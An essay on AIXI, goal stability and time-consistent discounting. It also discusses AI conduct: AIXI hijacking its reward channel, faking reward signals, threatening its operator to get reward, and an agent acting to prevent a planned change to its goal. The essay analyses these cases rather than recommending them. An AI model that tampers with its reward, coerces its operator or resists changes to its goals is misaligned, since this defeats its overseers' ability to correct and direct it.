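The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about induction. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support two conflicting predictions about emeralds after the date. Grue at first seems artificial to most people because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that this depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean the reverse of grue, blue until the date and green afterwards. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue until the date, then bleen", and would think green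 was the artificial one.

We can do the same with paperclips and staples. Let a "claple" be a paperclip made by cycle 100 or a staple made later, and let a "stip" be a staple made by cycle 100 or a paperclip made later. The flipping agent then makes claples throughout, while an agent that makes only paperclips switches from claples to stips in cycle 101.

One vocabulary is more convenient than the other. A worker who finds an item on the floor can see that it is a paperclip, but has to know when the agent made it to say whether it is a claple. The flipping agent therefore needs a clock, while the other agent doesn't. AIXI always has a clock, since it can count the cycles in its history. But an agent can need to know the time to pursue a goal that doesn't change, as a night watchman does when he has to lock the gate at ten.

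Program length is measured relative to a universal Turing machine, which serves as the language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examine how much depends on the choice of machine. A theorem shows that changing the machine changes the length of the shortest description of something by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. The constant hardly matters with enough data, but a date takes only about 10 bits to specify, and the constant can easily be larger than that. One could design a universal machine on which "make claples" is short and "make paperclips" needs a date.

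Leike and Hutter show that no theorem of this kind can hold for AIXI's behavior unless we assume more about the machine. Their main construction, which they call a dogmatic prior, starts with any computable policy, such as making paperclips forever, and adds a special environment to the mixture that AIXI considers. As long as the agent follows the policy, the special environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture. Once the agent departs from the policy, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever.

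The special environment gets a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the total weight, and the ordinary mixture gets the remaining $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the shares are about 99% and 1%. The prior still counts as universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight. While AIXI follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so nothing that it sees can count against the special environment. Departing from the policy is worth at most

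$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

on a scale where 1 means the maximum reward in every cycle. AIXI therefore follows the policy for as long as the ordinary mixture predicts an average reward above $\varepsilon$ for doing so.

If AIXI has a finite lifetime, we can choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that it never departs from the policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that, for any policy, some universal prior makes that policy the only optimal one. With the right prior, an AIXI agent at the bench would make paperclips in all 200 cycles, although they earn no reward after cycle 100. With another, it would make staples only in prime-numbered cycles. Both agents would maximise expected reward given their beliefs.

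A second construction, the indifference prior, makes every policy equally good over a finite lifetime. On the machine that produces this prior, each program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. Every possible scrambling has the same weight, so no action is expected to do better than any other. If this AIXI switched to staples in cycle 101, it would do so only because of how it breaks ties.

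These results extend Shah's point to an agent that maximises reward by definition. Shah puts the arbitrary policy into the utility function, while the dogmatic prior puts it into the agent's beliefs and leaves the sum of rewards unchanged. So behavior alone can't show that an agent is pursuing reward either.

Leike and Hutter consider both machines unnatural, which seems right, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. They discuss the idea that a short program should be enough to translate between a natural machine and some reference machine. The dogmatic machine does surprisingly well by this test in one direction. With $\varepsilon$ at a thousandth, it needs only 10 bits to imitate the ordinary machine, about as many as it takes to specify the date. Translating the other way takes a longer program, because that program has to contain the policy. In any case,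 somebody still has to choose the reference machine. Markus Müller had earlier tried to identify natural machines by how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

People who argue about paperclips in English share a language in which paperclips are simpler than claples, and that may be enough for most purposes. But it is a weak reason to say that the flipping agent really has two goals, because in a different language the other agent's goal would be the one that includes a date.

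### The saver and the werewolf

The best reply to this view comes from ordinary planning. At 30, a woman plans to save until she is 65 and then spend. Her bank balance rises for decades and then falls. She is still following her original plan when she starts spending, though someone who saw only the balance might think she had started to want the opposite of what she wanted before.

The saver saves in order to spend, and both serve a comfortable life. Making paperclips doesn't serve making staples, so a critic could fairly object that the saver is too easy a case. But two phases can belong to one plan without sharing a purpose. Someone may want the tree in the town square lit in December and dark in January without changing her mind on New Year's Day, even if she has no deeper reason for choosing that date.

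In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a useful definition of a fixed goal. In a common picture of advanced AI, a system has one final goal in an outer loop, or "wrapper", that directs all its abilities, and nothing inside the system can alter that goal. nostalgebraist doubts that capable systems need this structure, since humans are capable without it and often allow or even welcome changes to their goals. One commenter on the question uses "AIXI-like" for systems with fixed goals.

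According to a footnote, the question depends only on whether an agent's preferences are fixed, not on whether they are consistent. A goal is fixed in this sense if no process inside the agent rewrites it. A fixed goal can still refer to dates. For example, a utility function that counts paperclips up to cycle 100 and staples afterwards can stay unchanged for all 200 cycles. An agent with a timer that replaces "paperclips" with "staples" in its goal does not have a fixed goal, even if it makes the same products in the same order.

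Another reply to nostalgebraist gives an example of goals that do change. Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and her two selves want very different things. Once she is strong enough, the human Alice will tend to chain up the werewolf, brainwash it or find a cure. If neither self can win outright, one may keep turning a switch on while the other keeps turning it off, and both waste their efforts. They would do better to agree on a compromise and become a single agent that pursues it. The commenter compares such a person to a group of agents fighting over resources.

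Alice's timetable is as regular as the saver's. Astronomers can predict full moons, so a fairly short utility function could assign her human aims to most nights and the werewolf's aims to the rest. It might fit everything she does at home and in the woods, but it would wrongly predict what she does on the afternoon before a full moon, when she goes out to buy a chain.

Some changes lie between these cases. Another commenter mentions a nine-year-old boy who doesn't care whether girls like him but probably will in about five years. He hasn't planned for this change as the saver has, and he may not want to prevent it. A student who hopes university will change what she cares about is closer to the saver. She can't say what her later aims will be, but she already wants her later self to be able to follow them.

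The saver and werewolf cases differ in whether the earlier phase endorses the later one. The saver at 40 wants her 70-year-old self to spend the money, while the human Alice does not want the werewolf to get its way. We can check for this endorsement when testing an agent, well before anything switches.

Suppose that two agents have just finished cycle 60. The first has the date in its utility function, and the second has the timer. They compare a future in which the bench produces 40 more paperclips and then 100 staples with one in which it produces 140 more paperclips. The first agent scores these futures 140 and 40. The second still counts only paperclips, so it scores them 40 and 140. Both agents will count staples from cycle 101, but at cycle 60 only the first wants to. Austin Long, a LessWrong commenter, expects an agent in the second's position to act to make the change in its goal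 less likely.

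## The view that AIXI has no goal about the world

The agent with the date and the agent with the timer each contain a rule that counts products, so we can ask whether that rule stays the same. AIXI contains no such rule. Some people conclude that AIXI never had a goal about paperclips or staples, so it makes no sense to ask whether its goal changed in cycle 101.

### What the equation leaves out

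A goal about the world requires a ranking of states of the world. The programs in AIXI's equation may well contain such states. One program might simulate the bench in detail, including a tray that fills up with paperclips. But the equation uses only a program's length and the observations and rewards it outputs, and has no term for what is in the tray.

For example, suppose that only two programs fit AIXI's history. In Workshop, which is 20 bits long, the press makes real paperclips and the camera films them. In Projector, which is 23 bits long, the press makes nothing, and a projector shows the camera a picture of a paperclip. Both programs output a reward of 1 each time the agent uses the press. In either program, a hand tool on the bench makes a real paperclip every second cycle and earns a reward for it. The two programs produce the same output whatever the agent does.

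Workshop has eight times the weight of Projector, so its probability is 8/9. An agent that wanted real paperclips would expect 8/9 of a paperclip per cycle from the press and 1/2 from the tool, so it would use the press. If the two lengths were swapped, it would expect 1/9 from the press and would use the tool instead. AIXI would use the press in both cases, because in either world the press earns a reward of 1 per cycle and the tool earns 1/2.

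According to LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI*, an agent that learns by Solomonoff's method treats the world as "a sort of qualia factory", a complicated mechanism that outputs experiences.

Adding the missing ranking would be hard. AIXI's programs share a format for inputs and outputs, but they needn't have anything else in common. One may track atoms, another may keep a list of named objects, and a third may work in a way no human would recognise. A function that counted paperclips would have to find them in every one of these programs.

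### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong ran into this problem when he posted a draft of *General purpose intelligence* on LessWrong. The draft defends the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong needed examples of very intelligent agents with arbitrary goals, and AIXI seemed to provide them all. He called it the best possible maximiser of utility functions and wrote that AIXI and its computable relatives "work for whatever utility function is plugged into them", which made the thesis look trivially true in theory.

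A commenter on *General purpose intelligence* replied that this was false because AIXI, by definition, can maximise only a sensory reward channel. The commenter added that one could replace the reward with another function of AIXI's sensory data, but not with a utility function over the future of its environment, at least without major rewriting. The commenter credited Daniel Dewey with showing that the problem is not easy to fix. Armstrong accepted the correction and said he would see what he could rescue.

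The published version is more careful. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong calls AIXI the best of the agents that maximise a reward signal. He adds that we can pair any measurable goal with such a signal, by rewarding the agent when it achieves the states of the world that the goal favours. In a footnote, he sets aside the "symbol grounding problem", roughly the problem of connecting a symbol like "paperclip" to actual paperclips.

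The new wording describes AIXI correctly, but it puts the goal of making paperclips in the reward rule, not in the agent. Pairing the agent with that rule works only while the reward tracks paperclips. Hutter, who invented AIXI, and his coauthors Cohen and Vellambi concede in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks" because it eventually turns to hijacking its reward.

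The orthogonality thesis survives all this because it claims only that, for every goal, some possible agent has it, and that agent need not be AIXI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Orthogonality Thesis*. He grants that AIXI*tl*, the cut-down version of AIXI, can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, and that it would not be easy to make it care about creating huge diamonds. But the thesis does not claim that every agent design can have every goal.

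His main illustration doesn't depend on AIXI either. Suppose an alien credibly offers us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips each plan would produce, or looking for one that produces a lot. If someone who wants the money can do this, so can an agent that just wants paperclips.

In the illustration, AIXI resembles the person who wants the money. A second agent would use the same skill without being paid, but the commenter objects that we can't get this agent by plugging a new function into AIXI.

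So the objection does prevent Armstrong from using one formula to cover every goal. His published paper offers another theoretical agent, a supercomputer outside the universe that uses the laws of physics to compute what will happen. It advises an obedient agent that is inside the universe and has some measurable goal. This avoids much of the difficulty with AIXI, since the supercomputer starts with information about what kind of world it is dealing with. Yudkowsky also says that one can write a formula for an agent that pursues any given goal, provided the agent has unlimited computing power and is larger than its environment.

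Another commenter on Armstrong's draft instead concluded from AIXI that general problem solving and real-world motivation are separate problems. He challenged readers to make AIXI maximise paperclips without it also looking for ways to show itself pictures of them, which he thought might be impossible. That seems too pessimistic about agents in general, but it is a fair warning that solving the first problem doesn't solve the second.

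### Does AIXI have a utility function?

People in other forum discussions go further and say that AIXI has no goal at all. One commenter calls it a bad example of an agent that preserves its goals, because it has only a sequence of past observations and rewards. He says it could acquire a goal by modifying itself, but it would then no longer be AIXI.

This leaves out the sum of future rewards, which AIXI uses to choose between plans. A record of the past alone would give it no basis for choosing one action over another.

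A second commenter makes a more careful claim, that AIXI has no fixed cost function. Someone had asked him how AIXI converts each state of the world into a single number, which didn't look simple. He answered that it doesn't, because reward is a "feature" of AIXI's input rather than something AIXI computes from the other features. In machine learning, a feature is one item in the input data, such as the number of rooms in a table of house prices. AIXI predicts reward the same way it predicts the next frame from the camera.

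When AIXI considers a possible future, each candidate program predicts the rewards along with the observations. AIXI can therefore be right about an event and wrong about its reward, as in cycle 101, when it correctly predicts that the press will make a paperclip but mispredicts the reward for it. A chess program that counts pieces applies its own scoring rule to each position it considers, so it can be wrong about which position it will reach but not about the score its rule gives that position.

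The commenter is right that AIXI learns the reward rule instead of starting with it. But adding up rewards and preferring the larger total is built into AIXI's equation, and that is a utility function over histories. So "AIXI has no utility function" is true only if it means a function over states of the world.

The other person in that discussion also complained that leaving the reward to a human operator only passes the hard part to the operator. That is a good objection to using AIXI as proof that intelligence is simple, but it doesn't show that AIXI has no goal.

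### Wanting something from your own experience

A goal doesn't have to be about the outside world. A man with ringing in his ears wants to stop hearing it. If a pill gives him silence without repairing his ears, he has what he wanted. He can make plans to get it, succeed or fail, and give up other things for it. It would be strange to deny that this is a goal. AIXI's relation to reward is similar in these respects, whether or not it feels anything.

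Armstrong suggests an informal test in a footnote, by which an agent has goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. AIXI fails this test for paperclips, since it makes them under one reward rule and ignores them under another. It does much better for reward, since it will normally end up with a lot of it whether its bench rewards paperclips, rewards staples or has loose wires.

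Much of this dispute is only about the word "goal". Someone who says that AIXI has no goal and someone who says that its goal is reward may agree about the equation, about which tool AIXI would use at the bench and about what it would do with the wires. They may also agree that no goal changed in cycle 101. If so, they disagree only about whether a goal has to concern something outside the agent.

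The word "goal" matters more when people draw conclusions from it. Nothing in the argument supports the conclusion that AIXI is a passive machine that won't resist or scheme, though "AIXI has no goal" could suggest it. AIXI can threaten its operator to get a reward without caring about anything else in the operator's world. The question of whether someone could build a similar agent that did care about paperclips also remains, and it isn't about wording.

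### Which goals can reward express?

If AIXI pursues only reward, a person who wants it to do something else has to express that wish as a reward rule. This is always possible if Sutton's reward hypothesis is right that any goal can be recast as maximising an expected sum of rewards.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out when the reward hypothesis holds for a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles whose outcomes are histories. These preferences have to meet five conditions, of which the first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern and the fifth is new.

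| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, you prefer one or are indifferent | Having no view on how justice compares with happiness |
| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea |
| Independence | Mixing the same third gamble into two others doesn't change which you prefer | Paying extra for certainty (the Allais paradox, below) |
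| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of C, however small, for the sake of A |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same experience to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that experience | Wanting the second product to differ from the first |

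The first four conditions guarantee a utility function $u$ over histories, and they are already enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. Let the reward for a new experience $t$ after a history $h$ be the amount by which it raises the utility:

$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the full history minus that of the empty one, because all the other terms cancel. So the history with the most reward also has the most utility. But Bowling and colleagues point out that whoever computes the reward may need a complete memory of what has happened.

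Reinforcement learning usually works with something simpler, a "Markov" reward that depends only on the latest experience. This is why the fifth condition is needed. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when some Markov reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ give

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t$ is now the first experience and $h$ is everything after it. The empty history has a utility of zero.

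Here is a preference that no such reward can capture. An operator wants two products, one of each kind, in either order. After a paperclip she prefers a staple, and after a staple she prefers a paperclip. Write $P$ for the experience of making a paperclip and $S$ for that of making a staple. Her first preference requires

$$r(P)+\gamma(P)\,r(S) > r(P)+\gamma(P)\,r(P),$$

which means that $r(S)$ must be greater than $r(P)$. Her second preference requires

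$$r(S)+\gamma(S)\,r(P) > r(S)+\gamma(S)\,r(S),$$

which means that $r(P)$ must be greater than $r(S)$. Both can't be true. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure, where the acceptable policies are the ones that take different actions in two states. The trouble disappears if the latest experience also includes a record of the previous product.

A Markov reward can't express the time-indexed goal either, unless the observation includes a clock. Utility functions over snapshots of the world have the same limitation.

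AIXI's reward rules can depend on the whole history, so it isn't restricted to Markov rewards. For AIXI, the serious doubts are about the first four conditions.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) raise two such doubts in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. David Abel also co-wrote the paper by Bowling and colleagues. One doubt is about completeness. Some values, such as happiness and justice, may be impossible to compare, and it is not clear how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. A reward puts everything on one scale, so an operator with no view about how two values compare has to adopt one when she sets the rewards.

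Their other doubt is about independence, which rules out some attitudes to risk. In a simple version of the best-known example, from the economist Maurice Allais, many people would take a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, and many of them would also take a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. But the second pair of options is the first pair with a 75% chance of getting nothing mixed into both. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that $u(3000)$ is greater than $0.8\,u(4000)$, and the second implies the opposite. Maximising an expected sum can't produce both choices, even if the reward depends on the whole history.

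One can reply that these people are making a mistake, and that a reward need not reproduce it. Bowling and colleagues say roughly this about human irrationality in general, since they distinguish people's goals from how people actually pursue them. The reply is more convincing for Allais's gamblers than for someone who can't rank justice against happiness, because it is far from obvious that she has made a mistake. Abel and colleagues don't reject reward, but they recommend knowing what we give up by using it and being open to other ways of describing goals.

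Even when a preference meets every condition, the agent that receives the reward may not share it. Bowling and colleagues separately consider preferences held by a designer, who may observe things that the agent doesn't, as the operator might by looking into the tray every evening. For this case, they prove that some reward ranks the agent's policies as the designer does, assuming that the agent actually receives the reward that the designer's preferences call for. At a bench with loose wires, AIXI could make that assumption false by holding the wires together, even though the reward rule would still express the operator's wish for paperclips.

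## Whether AIXI ranks futures the same way at every step

People can agree on a test of whether AIXI changes how it ranks futures even if they disagree about whether reward is a proper goal. The test applies to complete histories, which run to the end of the agent's life.

An agent has a fixed goal in this sense if, at every cycle, it ranks the complete histories still open to it in the same order. A history is still open if it agrees with everything that has happened so far. Let $U_k$ be the utility function that the agent plans with in cycle $k$. Its goal is fixed if, for any cycles $j<k$ and any two complete histories $h$ and $h'$ that are open in cycle $k$,

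$$U_j(h) > U_j(h') \quad\text{exactly when}\quad U_k(h) > U_k(h').$$

The condition concerns how an agent ranks histories, not which actions it takes, so AIXI can meet it and still switch products when its beliefs change. The ranking must also be the one the agent plans with, so fitting a utility function to its behavior afterwards, as Shah did for the twitching robot, does not show that the agent meets the condition.

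Strictly, the agent should also rank gambles between histories the same way, since it rarely knows which history it will get. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, and in cycle 1 an agent weights the reward in cycle 150 by 3 and the reward in cycle 151 by 2. Later it lowers the second weight to 1. It still likes both rewards best, then the first alone, then the second alone. But its ranking of gambles has changed. It used to prefer a certain reward in cycle 151, worth 2, to an even chance of a reward in cycle 150, worth 1.5. Now it prefers the even chance, because the certain reward is worth only 1.

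An agent with a time-indexed goal ranks futures the same way at every step because the change is part of its plan from the start, as it is for the saver who plans to spend later. The agent whose timer replaces its utility function reverses its ranking in cycle 101.

AIXI also ranks futures the same way at every step if it maximizes total reward over a fixed lifetime. It stops counting past rewards, but these are the same in every history still possible, so leaving them out doesn't change the ranking.

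Suppose AIXI has made a paperclip and earned a reward of 1 in each of the first hundred cycles. In one possible future, it makes staples for the next hundred cycles and earns 1 for each. In another, it keeps making paperclips and earns nothing. The totals are 200 and 100 if AIXI counts from cycle 1, and 100 and 0 if it counts from cycle 101, so the staple future ranks higher either way. In a third future, paperclips keep earning rewards, and AIXI ranks it equal to the first. That ranking never changes, but AIXI learns in cycle 101 that the third future won't happen.

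So the switch to staples is not a change of goal by this test. That conclusion depends on the lifetime being fixed.

### A payment that AIXI never collects

With a fixed lifetime, the horizon does not move. Hutter also considers versions with a moving horizon, including one in which the agent maximises the next $h$ rewards in every cycle. He notes that this agent's plan in the next cycle can differ from its current plan.

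Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, show how badly this can go with a payment that grows while the agent waits. The agent may collect it once, in any cycle it likes, and collecting in cycle $k$ gives a reward of

$$\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

There are no other rewards. Their agent looks two cycles ahead, counting the present one, but the result is the same for any fixed number greater than one. Suppose AIXI looks five cycles ahead and already knows the rule, so it has nothing to learn.

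| Present cycle | Last cycle it counts | Reward for collecting now | Best plan | Reward under that plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.500 | Collect in cycle 5 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.667 | Collect in cycle 6 | 0.857 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.750 | Collect in cycle 7 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.800 | Collect in cycle 8 | 0.889 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.833 | Collect in cycle 9 | 0.900 |

In cycle 5, AIXI could carry out its original plan, but by then it would rather wait for cycle 9. It keeps waiting and never collects anything. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because an agent that looks a thousand cycles ahead always prefers to collect 999 cycles later.

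The reward rule and AIXI's beliefs about it stay the same throughout. In cycle 1, collecting in cycle 5 is worth 0.833 and collecting in cycle 6 is worth nothing, because cycle 6 lies beyond the horizon. In cycle 2, the same two histories are worth 0.833 and 0.857. AIXI has learned nothing new and can still bring about either history, but it now ranks them in the opposite order, so it fails the test.

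With a fixed lifetime of 200 cycles, AIXI plans from the start to collect in cycle 200, for a reward of 0.995. It has the same plan in cycles 2 and 199, and carries it out.

A third agent discounts, meaning it gives later rewards less weight. Under geometric discounting at 0.9 per cycle, a reward counts for 0.9 of its value if it is one cycle away, 0.81 if two cycles away, and so on. Here is what each plan is worth to the agent.

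| Collect in cycle | Payment | Worth in cycle 1 | Worth in cycle 2 | Worth in cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 | – |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.583 | 0.648 | 0.720 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.547 | 0.608 | 0.675 |

Collecting in cycle 3 is the best plan in every column, so the agent does that and never revises its plan. Each time a cycle passes, the value of every remaining plan rises by the same factor, 1/0.9, so their ranking stays the same. A more patient agent with a discount of 0.999 would wait until cycle 31 and would also never revise its plan.

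### Which weights keep the order

Lattimore and Hutter's definition covers all these agents. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent in cycle $k$ gives to the reward in cycle $t$. In cycle $k$, it maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t\ge k} d^k_t\, r_t.$$

They call a set of weights time consistent if, in every environment, the plan that is best by the weights of one cycle is also best by the weights of any other, for the part of the future that both cover. Their main theorem says that this holds exactly when, for each $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

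$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad\text{for all } t\ge k.$$

In other words, the agent may rescale its remaining weights but must keep their ratios. For an agent that maximises a weighted sum of rewards, this amounts to the ranking condition above, because multiplying all the remaining weights by one positive number can't change how the agent ranks futures.

The harder half of the theorem is that any change in a ratio reverses the agent's preference in some choice. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) prove this in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, a longer version of the paper, by offering the agent a choice between a smaller reward at one time and a reward of 1 later. If the ratio of the two weights changes, they can set the smaller reward so that the agent's preference reverses.

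Hyperbolic discounting can reverse an agent's ranking of two rewards as they get closer. In its simplest form, it divides a reward by one plus the number of cycles the agent has to wait. Suppose the choice is between 0.7 in cycle 10 and 1 in cycle 11. In cycle 1, these are worth 0.7/10 and 1/11, or 0.070 and 0.091, so the agent plans to wait for the larger reward. In cycle 10, they are worth 0.7 and 0.5, so it takes the smaller one. Many people similarly prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day.

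| Weighting | Weight in cycle $k$ of a reward in cycle $t$ | Time consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to the last cycle, then 0 | Yes |
| Moving horizon of $H$ cycles | 1 if $t-k<H$, otherwise 0 | No |
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$, with $\kappa>0$ | No |
| Power | $t^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$ | Yes |

If the weights depend only on how long the agent has to wait, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice. The economist Robert Strotz showed this in 1955 for continuous time. Lattimore and Hutter also allow the weights to depend on the agent's age, which makes many more consistent choices possible. With power discounting, for example, an agent in cycle 10 looks about ten cycles ahead, and an agent in cycle 1,000 looks about a thousand ahead. The agent becomes more farsighted without reversing its preferences,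 because the weight of cycle 2,000 relative to cycle 1,500 is the same whenever it compares them.

The theorem also separates two proposals that Hutter had treated as roughly alike in 2003, power discounting and a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age. He thought the growing horizon had some appeal because people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived. The growing horizon is inconsistent, since a reward beyond it has no weight at first and full weight later. If such an agent first hears of the growing payment in cycle 2, it counts rewards in cycles 2 and 3 and decides to wait. In cycle 3 it counts rewards through cycle 5 and waits again, and it never collects. An agent with power discounting collects as soon as it hears of the offer.

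An agent that counts all future rewards equally and lives for ever can rank futures the same way at every step and still never collect a reward. When collecting one cycle later is always slightly better, it has no best plan. In a similar example from Hutter, an agent earns $l$ days of holiday for every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, and only holidays bring reward. With a lifetime of 210 days, it does best to work for 14 days and take the other 196 off. The longer the lifetime, the longer it works first, and in the limit it works for ever. Lattimore and Hutter rule out such cases by assuming that the rewards available in the environment eventually shrink fast enough if the weights don't.

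### What "maximise reward" leaves out

The fixed-lifetime agent collects in cycle 200, the geometric agent collects in cycle 3, and the moving-horizon agent never collects. All three know the same reward rule and maximise reward. So "maximise reward" is a complete description of a goal only once we specify how much the reward in each cycle counts.

Hutter calls the choice of horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in AIXI. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, lists the horizon function among the model's parameters, along with its sets of possible actions, observations and rewards. AIXI therefore has reward as its single, unchanging goal when its lifetime is fixed, but not when its horizon moves.

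One way to avoid choosing weights is to build them into the environment's rewards. Lattimore and Hutter mention an earlier proposal by Shane Legg and Hutter to drop explicit discounting, since the reward rule can make later rewards smaller. If the reward for collecting in cycle $k$ were $0.9^k\cdot k/(k+1)$, an agent that counted all cycles equally would collect in cycle 3, as the geometric agent does. But then whoever sets the reward rule has to decide how much each cycle should count.

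In 2003, Hutter's favourite option was to give cycle $k$ the weight $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number $k$. Each cycle's weight never changes, so the weighting is consistent. The weights fall more slowly than any computable weighting with a finite total, which makes the agent extremely farsighted. Oddly, a reward in cycle $10^{100}$ counts for far more than a reward in most of the cycles just before it, because a short program can output $10^{100}$.

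The moving-horizon agent's goal changes even though it can always be described as "as much reward as possible in the next five cycles", because "the next five cycles" refers to different cycles each time. Two sisters who each want the last slice of cake for themselves could also describe their desires in the same words, but they want incompatible things. The agent in cycle 1 and the agent in cycle 2 conflict in the same way. The lobbyist has no such conflict, because she can agree with herself before and after the election about which dinners were worth having.

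### Agents that see the change coming

Lattimore and Hutter also ask what an agent should do if it knows that its weights will change. They treat the agent as a series of players, one for each cycle. Each player chooses a single action and judges the outcome by its own weights.

In their example, the first player can take a reward of 4 and end the game, or take 1 and pass the choice to the second player. The second player can then take 3 immediately, or take 1 and wait until the next cycle for 3. The first player gives the three cycles weights of 2, 1 and 2, so it values taking the 4 at 8. It values passing at 9 if the second player waits, but only 5 if the second player takes the 3 immediately. The second player gives the last two cycles weights of 3 and 1, so it values taking the 3 immediately at 9 and waiting at 6. The first player can predict that the second will take the 3 immediately,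 so it takes the 4.

Reasoning back from the end in this way leads to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own choices, whatever has happened so far. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such equilibrium exists under their assumptions, even if the agent lives forever.

There may be several equilibria, though. For the growing payment and a two-cycle horizon, Lattimore and Hutter find two, one in which the agent is willing to collect in odd-numbered cycles and one in which it is willing in even-numbered cycles. By the same reasoning, a five-cycle horizon gives five. In the best of these for the first player, the agent is willing to collect in cycles 5, 10, 15 and so on. The player in cycle 5 does collect, because it expects that if it waits, nobody will collect until cycle 10, which is beyond its horizon. The agent then gets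 its 0.833 after all. But nothing in the theory makes the players settle on this equilibrium instead of one of the other four, which Lattimore and Hutter take as another reason to use consistent weights.

The agent might instead restrict its own later choices. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning because he knows how he will feel in the evening. Suppose AIXI is offered a lock in cycle 1 that would make it collect in cycle 5. If it expects its later selves to put off collecting forever, its best alternative is to take 0.5 now, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.333 for the lock.

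### Is this only bad planning?

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call time inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent is wrong about what it will do later. On this account, the agent that never collects has a faulty planner but an unchanged goal.

It is certainly wrong about what it will do. In cycle 1 it expects to collect in cycle 5, and it won't. A commenter on *Universal agents and utility functions* points out where the mistake comes from. When AIXI works out what it would do in the next cycle, it uses its present horizon, although by then the horizon will have moved. (Another commenter replies that the horizon is configurable, which is true and means that the mistake is avoidable.)

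But correcting the forecast doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose AIXI predicts its later choices perfectly and buys the lock. In cycle 2, it would pay up to 0.024 to have the lock reset from cycle 5 to cycle 6. In cycle 1, it would have paid to prevent that. Its beliefs about the payments, the lock and its own future behavior are the same in both cycles. If two people agreed about all the facts and still worked toward opposite outcomes, we would say they wanted different things, and it is hard to see why the same shouldn't apply to one agent at two times. Everitt and colleagues' remedy also goes beyond better forecasting by giving the agent a fixed lifetime, which changes the rewards it counts.

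The objection is right about many real programs. A chess program that looks six moves ahead has a moving horizon only because it can't search to the end of the game. Its designers want it to win, and they use the position after six moves to estimate its chances. On a faster computer, they would let it search further. The short look-ahead is a flaw in the planning, though usually a mild one. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs with fixed look-aheads seldom show serious inconsistency, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

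They also prove that small inconsistencies cause only small losses. The loss, measured with the weights of cycle 1, is at most the sum of the changes in the weights from one cycle to the next. An agent that discounts at 0.9 per cycle but can look only 100 cycles ahead would lose less than 0.0003, out of a maximum possible total of about 9. With the growing payment, the agent loses nothing even if it looks only five cycles ahead, and it still collects in cycle 3.

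AIXI has unlimited computing power by definition, so a limit on computation can't explain a horizon five cycles away. A reward in the sixth cycle has a weight of zero, and the equation contains no other quantity that the five-cycle sum could be estimating. The builder may have had one in mind, such as the total reward over a lifetime of unknown length. In that case the builder's goal stays fixed while the agent's changes every cycle.

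## What agents do when their utility function is about to be rewritten

The agent with a date in its goal and the agent with a timer can make the same products in the same cycles. They rank futures differently, but an observer can't see those rankings. What the agents do before the switch can help the observer tell them apart, if they know the switch is coming.

Suppose that in cycle 90 the agent can stop making paperclips for five cycles and build a machine instead. The machine will produce 20 extra staples after cycle 100 and has no other use.

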